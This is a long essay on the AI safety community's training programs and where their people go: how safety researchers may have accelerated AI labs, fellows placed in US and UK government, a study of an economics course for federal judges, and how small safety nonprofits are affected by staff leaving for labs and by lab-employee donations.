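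Guesses about how much safety researchers sped up AI range from a week or two, Christiano's figure for ChatGPT's effect on investment, to two to four years, another commenter's upper limit for the whole community. These figures measure different things, and none comes from a detailed model. A total of several months to a year or two seems more plausible than either extreme, because the researchers influenced three leading labs at once but other capable groups were not far behind.

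### Who should get credit for the labs

Concern about AI risk also helped create the labs. Shane Legg was giving talks about the dangers of human-level AI before he co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who made the first major investment. Jaan Tallinn, who also funds AI safety work, later bought a stake of about 1%. Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and Holden Karnofsky arranged a grant to OpenAI. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, and wealthy supporters of AI safety funded their new company's early growth.

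A commenter on Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wasn't sure whether capacity building should be blamed for all three labs, but concluded that if so, it has probably done far more harm than good.

Bergal replied that anyone who counts the labs as a harm must also count the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risks as a benefit. She thought that without that movement, AI would have advanced somewhat more slowly, but the world would have understood the dangers less and had less time to prepare usefully. Habryka found it plausible, but not obvious, that the total effect was strongly negative. He gave a lot of weight to having a group of people who had publicly worried about AI for years, for altruistic reasons, and whom others could turn to when the danger became clearer.

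Their demand for consistent accounting is fair, but it also applies to the benefits. If rivals would soon have founded similar labs, other people might also have started to worry about AI once they saw what it could do. It would be wrong to treat only the labs, or only the warnings, as inevitable. The warnings may have been harder to replace, because companies can make money from better AI, while few people earn much by studying its risks years in advance.

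Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising advanced AI, told Ngo that he would have made the same research choices as Christiano, and that if those choices had made things worse, he ought to change his own work. But he wanted a more careful estimate of the benefits. Current models mostly refrain from doing the damage they could do, write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, and can help with work that no automatic test can grade. Marks thought safety researchers deserved some of the credit.

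Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but put most of it down to luck. It is hard to tell who is right, because some of the benefits come from building AI out of language models. If the alternative was AI that learned by trial and error in virtual worlds, as DeepMind's leaders expected, then the researchers who pushed for language models may have sped up AI progress and also made AI safer.

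### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

A later case began at Epoch AI, a small nonprofit that measures trends in AI, such as how fast models improve and how much computing power they use. In April 2025, three of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces and tests for training AI agents.

They said they wanted to automate all work, which they expected to produce vast abundance and higher living standards. They also pointed out that the potential market was enormous, because American workers earn about $18 trillion a year. Epoch itself stayed a nonprofit and kept publishing measurements of AI progress.

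This is capability work by almost any definition, and the founders didn't present it as anything else. With WebGPT, by contrast, a safety argument helped to recruit people. Someone who believes that faster automation would do enormous good can work toward it without giving up any of their priorities, so this case doesn't require Ngo's explanation that researchers deceive themselves about their motives.

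The case is evidence against the assumption that people who leave a small organization will still share its supporters' worries. It also shows how easily some skills transfer. A researcher who can design a good test of what AI agents can do can also design tasks to train them, and labs will pay for both kinds of work.

### What the history says about today's alumni

The people who developed RLHF and the first chatbots did not train in today's fellowships. MATS, for example, ran its first full-scale cohort in summer 2022, after OpenAI had announced InstructGPT. Their work is therefore evidence of what safety-minded people can do at a lab, but not of what training programs have done.

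The AI safety field was also tiny. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an early estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 researchers in machine learning as a whole. OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people, less than 2% of the company's roughly 400 employees, but a team that makes up a small share of a lab's staff can still have a large effect.

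But the researchers in these cases had authority or good timing that a new fellow usually lacks. Amodei could direct most of a new supercomputer to one model. Irving arrived at DeepMind with knowledge of a rival's research when few of his new colleagues took language models seriously. Today thousands of people work on improving language models, and labs already know that chatbots are valuable. An average fellow who joins a lab now will almost certainly speed it up much less than Christiano or Irving did.

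The choice of research may matter more than the number of alumni, since RLHF spread to all three labs through published research. Ngo suspects that scalable oversight will be the next safety research to advance capabilities, because grades for hard-to-check work are also valuable training data. He is equally worried about training AI to do alignment research, since the same skills would help it do capability research. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists this kind of work among the strategies most likely to repeat past mistakes, along with trusting Anthropic as people once trusted OpenAI.

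*Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were highly correlated with general capability, according to a commenter on Ngo's essay who had worked on the study. A fellow who raises a model's score on one of those benchmarks might only be making the model more capable rather than safer.

A program that wants to avoid this could ask mentors to explain why a project would help safety more than it would help a lab's product. It would also have to teach fellows to judge the answer. Another commenter doubted that the average MATS scholar knew the main arguments about catastrophic risk well. Someone else complained that junior researchers had copied Redwood's work on control without understanding the reasons for it, partly because training programs expected them to start building things by the third day. That commenter wanted them to spend six weeks reading and writing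 first, which is at least half of a typical fellowship.

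## Alumni in government

Some people who trained in AI safety work for governments, which can make rules for every lab. But these officials answer to elected politicians, who can ignore their advice, replace them or close their office.

### Ways into government

Congress and federal agencies have few staff who understand AI well, and some nonprofits offer to pay specialists' salaries while they work there. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows this, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

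Fellows in the Horizon placement program serve for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon pays the fellows, and the host organization directs their work.

In a 2026 job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing another 35 that year. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives a figure of over 150 people, from Horizon's review of 2025. The larger number probably includes people from Horizon's other programs.

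Horizon's claims about what fellows do next have become more modest. When it recruited its 2026 cohort, Horizon said that 100% of its alumni had gone on to full-time policy or public service jobs or graduate study. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, repeated the 100% figure without mentioning graduate study. In its 2026 job advertisement, Horizon says only that "a large majority" stay in policy and public service. None of these figures separates alumni who stayed in government from those who took policy jobs at think tanks or companies.

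TechCongress places technologists in Congress to advise on AI and other subjects, including cybersecurity, privacy and energy, so it is not an AI safety program. According to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), it had placed 130 fellows, 35 of whom (27%) had become full-time congressional staff. Its *Where They're Serving* lists another 15 fellows placed in 2026.

The share who stay in public service more broadly is less clear. TechCongress says on a jobs board that over two thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, but elsewhere it says that two thirds work in the public sector and "social impact", which could include charities. Its example is an alumna, Victoria, who left Congress for Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture, and later became a director of AI policy in a federal economic office.

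Research fellowships such as those at GovAI and IAPS lead to government jobs less directly. Studying a policy problem may help a fellow get a job advising officials on it, but GovAI's list of alumni in government doesn't show what share of fellows got such jobs.

Policy researchers can also influence officials without joining the government. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND who had worked in the Biden White House, wrote that he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. That September he testified to a Senate panel about threats to human survival. Senator Mitt Romney told the panel that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

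Governments also directly recruit technical researchers to test frontier models. UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving and the MATS alumnus Joseph Bloom, and its US counterpart hired Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF.

### What they could decide

Christiano became head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. His job was to design and run tests for AI abilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on such testing, according to *Paul Christiano* by NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the institute. He could therefore influence which dangers the government looked for and what it counted as evidence of them.

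He had less say over whether a model was released. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). The companies took part voluntarily, so a worrying result would not by itself have stopped a release.

Christiano also worked for the institute under the Trump administration, though with a different title. In his MATS mentor profile, *Paul Christiano*, he describes himself as a technical advisor at the institute and executive director of the Alignment Research Center.

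In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the foundation said he would attend that board's meetings only as a nonvoting observer. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He may have more influence there over OpenAI's releases than he had over any lab's releases as a government official. The foundation's announcement mentions his work under two administrations, so his time in government may have helped him get the position.

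Jason Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that gets almost all its money from Coefficient Giving. From March 2021 to June 2022 he held several senior posts in the Biden White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security. He could therefore shape policy directly and bring in staff who shared his interests. He then became head of RAND, where he could decide how to spend more than $15 million that Coefficient Giving gave in 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity.

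Bloom, who heads a research team at UK AISI, has a narrower role. The head of such a team can usually decide which methods to develop and whom to hire, but the methods will do little good unless the labs use them or ministers act on the findings.

Most placed fellows have less authority than any of these three. Senator Martin Heinrich's office told Politico that its Horizon fellow always worked under senior aides and that the senator made the decisions. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time, but the fellowship work had mostly been on a law about computer chips and scientific research, which included some AI provisions.

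### The charge of undue influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows worked for Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had helped write a plan to require companies to get a license before working on advanced AI.

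Coefficient Giving set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first cohort. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this network would turn Congress's attention from current problems, such as bias and misinformation, to speculative ones. She also thought that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could meet the requirements. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that Congress might make only one serious attempt to regulate AI before losing interest. If so, work on distant risks would leave less time for present ones.

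Others objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He compared Horizon to a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only looked independent.

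Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or send fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon was now independent of Coefficient Giving, but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its funding Coefficient Giving still provided. A spokesperson for Coefficient Giving said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organization.

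The denial about screening is hard to assess. In a document last updated in August 2022, Coefficient Giving said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon could therefore have treated every applicant fairly and still attracted many who agreed with its funder.

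The claim that fellows served the labs' commercial interests is weaker. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to license advanced AI, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing, so the two companies most closely linked to the network did not want the same law. Moskovitz also promised to give any profit from his Anthropic investment to philanthropy. These points don't answer Raji's worry about attention, because fellows with no financial motive could still lead a senator to spend more time on one risk than another.

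Politico showed that the fellows had access. At least two attended a closed Senate meeting with technology executives, and Coefficient Giving said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. To show influence, one would need to find a bill or hearing that would have been different without them. The senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions, but they would probably have said so in any case. If the network's main aim was licensing, it had made little progress by late 2026, when the US government still left AI companies largely to regulate themselves.

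TechCongress has rules that address some of these objections. It takes no money from companies, gets at most 20% of its budget from any one funder, and avoids candidates with narrow policy agendas. Several funders with similar views could still pay for most of a program with these rules, but no single funder could threaten to close it by withdrawing.

When Raji and Venkatasubramanian made this charge, they wanted Congress to deal with the harms of current AI. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, used a similar argument against Biden's AI policy and Anthropic. Its article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* drew on government records about people Matheny had brought into the White House. It said these people went on to push for policies Anthropic supported, and that they and Matheny had ties to a nonprofit whose funder had invested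 in Anthropic.

The records show how a well-placed official can bring in others from the same network. They provide less evidence about placement programs, because Matheny left the White House in June 2022, when Horizon was only getting started. Anthropic's support for a policy also doesn't prove that the company brought it about, since officials who worried about dangerous AI might have wanted the same policy even if Anthropic had never existed.

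The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeats Stretton's complaint about Horizon word for word and adds that Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Horizon gave the same defense as before.

### When the government changes

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after returning to office in January 2025, but this did not abolish the AI Safety Institute. Kelly left in early February. Two weeks later, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that reported cuts at NIST seemed to mean the institute was finished.

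In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the U.S. AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. The administration dropped "safety" from the name and told the center to focus more on innovation. But CAISI kept testing frontier models, which gave people with Christiano's skills a reason to stay.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He held the job for four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a department official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials removed Burns once the White House realized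 he had worked for Anthropic.

That explanation fits the politics of the time. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Burns's experience at a frontier lab probably helped qualify him to test frontier models, but it also seems to have lost him the job. Training programs that send people to labs first, hoping they will later advise governments, run the same risk.

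Suspicion of safety researchers doesn't explain all of the turnover. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first administration, and he resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of NIST then took over as acting director.

The center has also stopped publishing its test results. On June 26, 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered it to stop (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office.

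Some critics fear the White House could tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Either way, if the staff's superiors keep a test secret, Congress, customers and journalists can't respond to it, so the staff's work helps only if those superiors act on it.

The UK's institute has been more stable. Labour kept it after replacing the Conservatives in July 2024, but changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the US center's $10 million.

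A researcher who joined the UK institute in 2024 has therefore had a better chance of finishing a long project than one who joined its US counterpart. This may be due more to broad agreement between the two main British parties about the institute than to its design. A future government could still cut its budget. Funding also can't give the institute legal power over the leading labs, most of which are American.

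Britain's reliance on people from the AI safety field has drawn criticism too. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated the country's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The complaint is more serious because stability may let the same group keep its influence for longer.

### What a two-week course did to judges

No published study has isolated the effect of an AI safety program on government decisions, but there is good evidence from a course for American judges. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studies the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which taught economics from 1976 to 1998. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

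The organizers paid for two weeks at a beachside hotel and let judges bring their families. Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson were among the lecturers. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations, which made the course controversial from its early years.

Judges who choose to take an economics course may already be changing their views, so comparing them with judges who never took it would be misleading. Ash and colleagues instead compared judges who all took the course, but in different years. Suppose one judge took it in 1980 and a colleague on the same court took it in 1984. If the first judge's rulings changed more than the colleague's between those years, the course may be the reason.

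The timing was partly accidental. The organizers invited every federal judge and admitted them in the order they applied, and from 1977 until the late 1980s more judges applied than the course could take. Courts also generally assign cases to judges at random, so the judges being compared should have had similar cases. The basic model was:

Outcome = judge's usual tendency + court and year + γ × (1 after the course, 0 before) + error

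The second term accounts for anything that affected a whole court in a given year, such as a new law. The number γ is the estimated effect of the course. The researchers applied the model to about 200,000 appeals and a million criminal sentences.

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal opinions | up about 0.3 standard deviations | faded over the long run |
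| Votes against labor and environmental regulators | up 16 to 17 percentage points | votes may have been shifting before the course |
| Sending a convicted defendant to prison | up about 6 percentage points | earlier trends may explain some of it |
| Length of sentence | up about 20% | depends more on the method used |

The rise in votes against regulators is large, but the researchers also found a trend in these votes during the three years before judges attended the course. When they made small changes to the model, the trend disappeared and the effect remained. Still, they could not rule out that some judges took the course because they were already becoming more conservative.

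The sentencing results suggest that judges applied the course's ideas beyond the subjects it taught. Criminal law was not a major part of the curriculum, yet judges gave harsher sentences afterward, perhaps because economists argued that severe penalties deter crime. For drug crimes, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. Friedman, who wanted to legalize drugs, used to start his lectures with that subject.

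In a smaller set of cases that experts had labeled liberal or conservative, the lowest estimate was that attending the course made a judge 5 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively in economics cases. With 40% of judges attending, that would raise the overall rate of conservative voting by 2 points. The rate rose by about 20 points from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s, so the course could account for a tenth of the increase. This is a rough calculation from an imprecise estimate.

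The study also bears on Horizon's defense that it neither screens fellows for their beliefs nor promotes particular policies. The Manne course took whoever applied first, including many judges appointed by Democrats, and taught mainstream economics. Judges' rulings still moved in a direction the course's donors probably liked. Ash and colleagues suggest that the lecturers' academic reputations made the material more persuasive than open advocacy would have been. The organizers also sent judges reading material and invited them to later events, and this continued contact may have caused part of the effect.

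Federal judges have more power to act on a new idea than junior officials do. They serve for life, so a president can't remove them over a course they took or a company they worked for. They also decide cases themselves, and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1% of appeals court decisions. A Horizon fellow, by contrast, writes advice for someone else and usually leaves within two years.

Law clerks are a closer comparison, since they are junior and temporary, and they work for a powerful person. Ash and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bonica and others, which found that a change in the ideology of a Supreme Court justice's clerks sometimes changed how the justice voted. Fellows in a senator's office might have a similar effect, although a senator also has to think about voters, donors and party leaders.

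The judges also had power before they took the course, whereas most AI fellowships train people who may never get any. A small organization that wants to influence government decisions might therefore achieve more by teaching the officials who already make them. Two weeks of an official's time would cost much less than two years of a fellow's salary, but a member of Congress would be harder to persuade to attend, and might lose the next election.

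## What small organizations lose and gain when staff leave for labs

When a staff member leaves a small organization for a lab or a ministry, the organization loses someone it may have spent years training. How much that loss matters depends on why it trained them and what it gets in return.

### Who pays for general skills

The economist Gary Becker distinguished two kinds of training in the early 1960s. General training, such as learning to program, makes a worker more productive at many employers, while specific training, such as learning a company's own accounting system, does so only at the employer that provides it.

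Suppose an engineer's work is worth $100,000 a year, and $40,000 of training would raise that to $160,000. If the skills are general, other employers will offer up to $160,000 afterward. The trainer has to match those offers to keep the engineer, so it never recovers its $40,000. Becker concluded that in a competitive market trainees would pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they learned, which here means earning $60,000 in the training year. If the skills are specific, other employers will still offer only $100,000, so the trainer can pay $130,000, keep $30,000 a year and recover its costs in 16 months.

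AI safety training is mostly general. A fellow who learns to run experiments on language models can run them at Redwood, at a lab or at a startup. As Becker described, MATS fellows pay some of the cost of their training by accepting a stipend well below a lab's pay, but donors cover most of the cost. Labs can then hire the fellows without having paid to train them.

A charity can accept losing staff to labs because its donors want safer AI and don't expect their money back. If a fellow does equally useful safety work at Anthropic, the donors got what they paid for. They lose out if the work is less useful there, or if Anthropic would have paid for the same training itself. A company or nonprofit that builds a niche product is in a worse position because it may need one particular engineer to keep the product working, and its customers won't pay for the good that engineer does elsewhere.

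Small organizations also hire people trained by other small organizations. Beth Barnes wrote that Redwood's community-building work had been the biggest single source of staff for ARC Evals, which later became METR, supplying three employees and two people on work trials. Redwood recovered none of the cost, but it helped staff the team that developed the idea of responsible scaling policies.

### Ought and Elicit

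Ought, a nonprofit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied how machines could help people think through questions whose answers are hard to check. In its early experiments, it split a hard question into small parts and gave each part to someone who saw little of the rest. If the answers to the parts could be combined into a good answer to the whole question, people might one day supervise a powerful AI system by checking many small steps.

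Once language models were good enough, Ought used them for some of the steps and built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarizes scientific papers. In 2023 Elicit became a separate company with about $9 million from investors. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a social purpose alongside profit.

William Saunders worked at Ought before joining OpenAI, where he helped train models to write critiques that made it easier for people to find flaws in an answer. This work was close to Ought's original question, and OpenAI had much stronger models to study it with. But he also worked on WebGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, so his move helped OpenAI build a product as well as pursue Ought's research. He later left OpenAI for Anthropic.

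Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who had run Ought together, left with its product, Elicit. It gave them paying users, shares to offer new engineers, and a constant supply of real questions for testing whether people could check a model's reasoning. But they had less freedom to study problems that scientists looking for a quick literature review wouldn't pay to solve, such as how to supervise AI that is smarter than people.

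The careers of three people can't show what happened to the rest of Ought's staff. Still, the need to sell a product probably changed the organization's priorities more than losing Saunders did, so a niche builder can lose its original purpose even if its leaders stay.

### Has Anthropic drained the independent field?

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Holden Karnofsky, defended Anthropic's decision to drop its implied promise to pause. In the comments in February 2026, people argued about which organizations had taken the field's best people. Oliver Habryka wrote that for about three years most of the field's resources, by his estimate around 60% of people and money, had gone into promises of this kind and the tests they relied on. He thought the effort had largely been wasted, and that people should have spent the time telling policymakers directly that AI might kill everyone.

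Someone who disagreed pointed out that interest in testing began before the promises, that tests are useful without them, and that most people in AI safety work on neither.

Barnes objected to the suggestion that METR had used up much of the field's talent. She said only two or three of its current employees had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter recognized about half the names on METR's staff list and named 14 people, including Barnes, Chris Painter, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Filan and Lawrence Chan. The commenter thought these people would probably be working on a related project if METR didn't exist.

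Barnes said that Nikola Jurkovic had come straight from university, Hjalmar Wijk had joined partway through a doctorate, and Cotra had been making grants. Barnes added David Rein, whom the commenter had missed, as the clearest example of someone METR had taken from technical safety work. She conceded that her original claim, which she had since limited to full-time jobs, was an overstatement.

Barnes counted people who had left full-time technical safety jobs, while the commenter counted people who would probably have done some kind of safety work anyway. The commenter's count is closer to what would have happened otherwise, although spending several years around the field doesn't guarantee anyone a job in it.

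Barnes then contrasted METR with Anthropic, where she could name 30 people with experience in technical safety work. She expected to be wrong about two or so. Of the 30, 21 had spent years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, including Jan Leike, Chris Olah, Daniel Ziegler, Amanda Askell and William Saunders. The other nine had worked on safety in universities or nonprofits: Sam Bowman, Collin Burns, Evan Hubinger, Akbir Khan, Tao Lin, Sam Marks, Ethan Perez, Fabien Roger and Kshitij Sachan.

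One reader agreed with her and called Anthropic's effect on the supply of safety researchers "massive" and negative. The reader thought Google DeepMind had done moderate harm, offset by the many people who prefer to live in London. Habryka accepted that METR had taken fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but ranked METR and Apollo next. Someone pointed out in reply that UK AISI was much larger than either.

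Barnes's list is weaker evidence than it first appears that labs drain staff from independent groups. Seventy percent of the people on it came to Anthropic from other labs, and one of the other nine, Burns, had also worked at OpenAI. But nine experienced researchers would be enough to staff a small organization, and the list leaves out people who went straight from a fellowship to Anthropic, some of whom a nonprofit might otherwise have hired.

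Barnes's list also leaves out people who didn't do technical research. Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving for Anthropic, partly to help design Claude's character. He wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but thought it plausible enough to be worth finding out. Habryka seems to consider writers and grantmakers scarcer than researchers. If that's right, a move like Carlsmith's is a bigger loss than you would infer from the list.

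Departures can also damage trust in the organization people leave. *casebash's shortform* argues that groups that forecast or test AI benefit from hiring some people who worry less about it, because such people counter bias. But if those hires use what they learned to profit from the AI boom, outsiders will share less with the group and funders will have less reason to support it. Epoch AI faced this risk when three of its researchers left to found Mechanize. A group that responds by hiring only people who share its worries may keep more staff but become worse at forecasting.

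### The pay gap

A nonprofit with generous donors can match the labs' cash salaries, and METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". The larger gap is in shares, which nonprofits can't offer and which make up nearly two thirds of Anthropic's personnel costs.

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the other employees average at most about $17 million. Early employees probably hold most of the non-founders' shares. New hires will receive shares at a price that already reflects the company's success, so the gap facing this year's fellows is much smaller than the average suggests.

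Matching lab salaries on a fixed budget also means employing fewer people. A nonprofit with $3 million a year for staff can employ 20 people at $150,000 each or ten at $300,000. The higher salary may, however, keep a researcher the organization could not replace.

Anthropic recruits in the same places as small organizations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

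### People and mentoring

Some people move from labs to small organizations. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she co-founded METR, according to Filan's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). Someone with that background knows how a lab works and whom to ask for access, which she could hardly have learned at METR.

Barnes also brought a conflict of interest, because she still owned shares in OpenAI. OpenAI had not let her donate them or give them to another employee, so in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of their eventual value. She later sold them all so that neither METR nor its critics would have to wonder whether the shares affected its work.

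When she left OpenAI, she signed an agreement not to criticize it, though she said fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. She thought labs discouraged criticism more through confidentiality agreements and informal pressure, such as being less willing to work with critics. A former employee who runs a nonprofit still faces that pressure if the nonprofit depends on labs for access.

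More often, people stay at the lab and give some of their time to mentoring. Hubinger, who mentored Marius Hobbhahn at MATS and encouraged him to start Apollo Research, now leads a team at Anthropic. A MATS mentor with four fellows spends at least 40 to 48 hours in meetings with them over a program, or a little over one working week. That makes up for little of what a small organization loses when a researcher leaves for good, unless one of the fellows starts an organization like Apollo.

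Mentoring can also help the lab, because its researchers learn which fellows to hire. A small organization might gain more from a lab researcher who helps with its own projects than from one who supervises fellows on the lab's projects.

### Donations from lab staff

The largest gain may be donations. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reports that OpenAI let current and former staff donate shares to charity in November 2025, after a delay of about 18 months. Some who had received six-figure grants of shares in 2019 could now give away millions of dollars.

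Anthropic's staff may give far more. Its founders have promised to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to its own fund. Including a program that matches employees' gifts, it expects about a fifth of its shares to go to public benefit, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*.

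Little of this money has reached nonprofits yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the founders can withdraw their pledges, and that the share price fell below its starting level within a week. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that more than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income to charity. That is equivalent to only about 1% of the current workforce, although others may give without a public pledge.

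Much of the money will probably go to global health, animal welfare or politics. But if 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, that would be $1.12 billion, or about seven times what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025.

Gifts on this scale could make the field dependent on the company it is supposed to watch. Anthropic's revised policy recommends that outside bodies with no financial interest in a developer review its safety claims. Karnofsky, who led the revision and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews.

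METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. That policy would allow a gift from an ordinary lab engineer, though METR said it had usually been stricter in practice. Epoch AI takes money from large labs. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from lab employees.

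A ban on company money doesn't remove the problem. If a nonprofit's main donors hold Anthropic shares, a finding that lowers the share price also reduces what those donors can give. Staff can notice this even if no donor asks for a favorable report.

Donors also influence which work gets done. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that nonprofits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". Anthropic's employees may prefer to fund model testing and alignment research, which they know and their company can use, over campaigns to stop the labs. Holly Elmore has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group, PauseAI US, because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. If the largest new donors work at Anthropic, the group's funding prospects are unlikely to improve.

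New donors could still make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it provided a large share of the money for AI safety, and asked others to correct its blind spots. Anthropic's staff can do so only if they decide for themselves what to fund. Those who are busy and have no experience of grantmaking may instead give their money to Coefficient Giving, which now advises other donors. Small organizations would then be no less dependent on Coefficient Giving, though it would have more money to give.

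### When labs train people themselves

A lab that runs its own fellowship can afford general training more easily than Becker's argument implies. It watches each fellow work for months, so it knows better than its rivals whom to hire, and it can offer a job first, as Anthropic has done with over a third of its past fellows.

When a company trains its own fellows, it relieves donors of some of the cost of training people for labs, but independent programs must then compete for applicants with a company that pays far more. They may lose many of the people who most want to work at a lab, though small organizations were least likely to keep those people.

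Independent programs can still do some things a lab probably won't. They can let a fellow study whether a company's safety claims are true, or how a government might enforce a pause. They can offer mentors from several labs, nonprofits and government bodies, so that fellows see more than one employer before they choose one. A program loses part of this advantage if most of its mentors work for the labs.

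Anthropic also plans to place 1,000 people in nonprofits for a year through Claude Corps, a $150 million fellowship described in AP's *Philanthropy Anthropic* (2026). That works out to $150,000 a fellow, and the program will be more than eight times the size of a MATS summer cohort. Claude Corps doesn't replace the safety programs, because its fellows will teach organizations to use AI rather than study its dangers. It could give small charities technical help they could never afford, and it will probably also make some of them regular users of Claude.

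### The shortage of managers and founders

Kairos and Constellation found that managers, founders and communicators were harder to hire than researchers, and blamed the lack of a career path. Would-be researchers can follow a series of programs, but people who want to run things have no such route, and organizations won't give an untested person an important post. The two nonprofits estimated that existing programs led to only five to ten hires a year in jobs such as running training programs.

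Only some jobs outside research at a safety organization require much knowledge of AI. An experienced accountant or lawyer can work there without it, but someone who runs a fellowship has to know which research is promising and which mentors are good, and few outsiders do.

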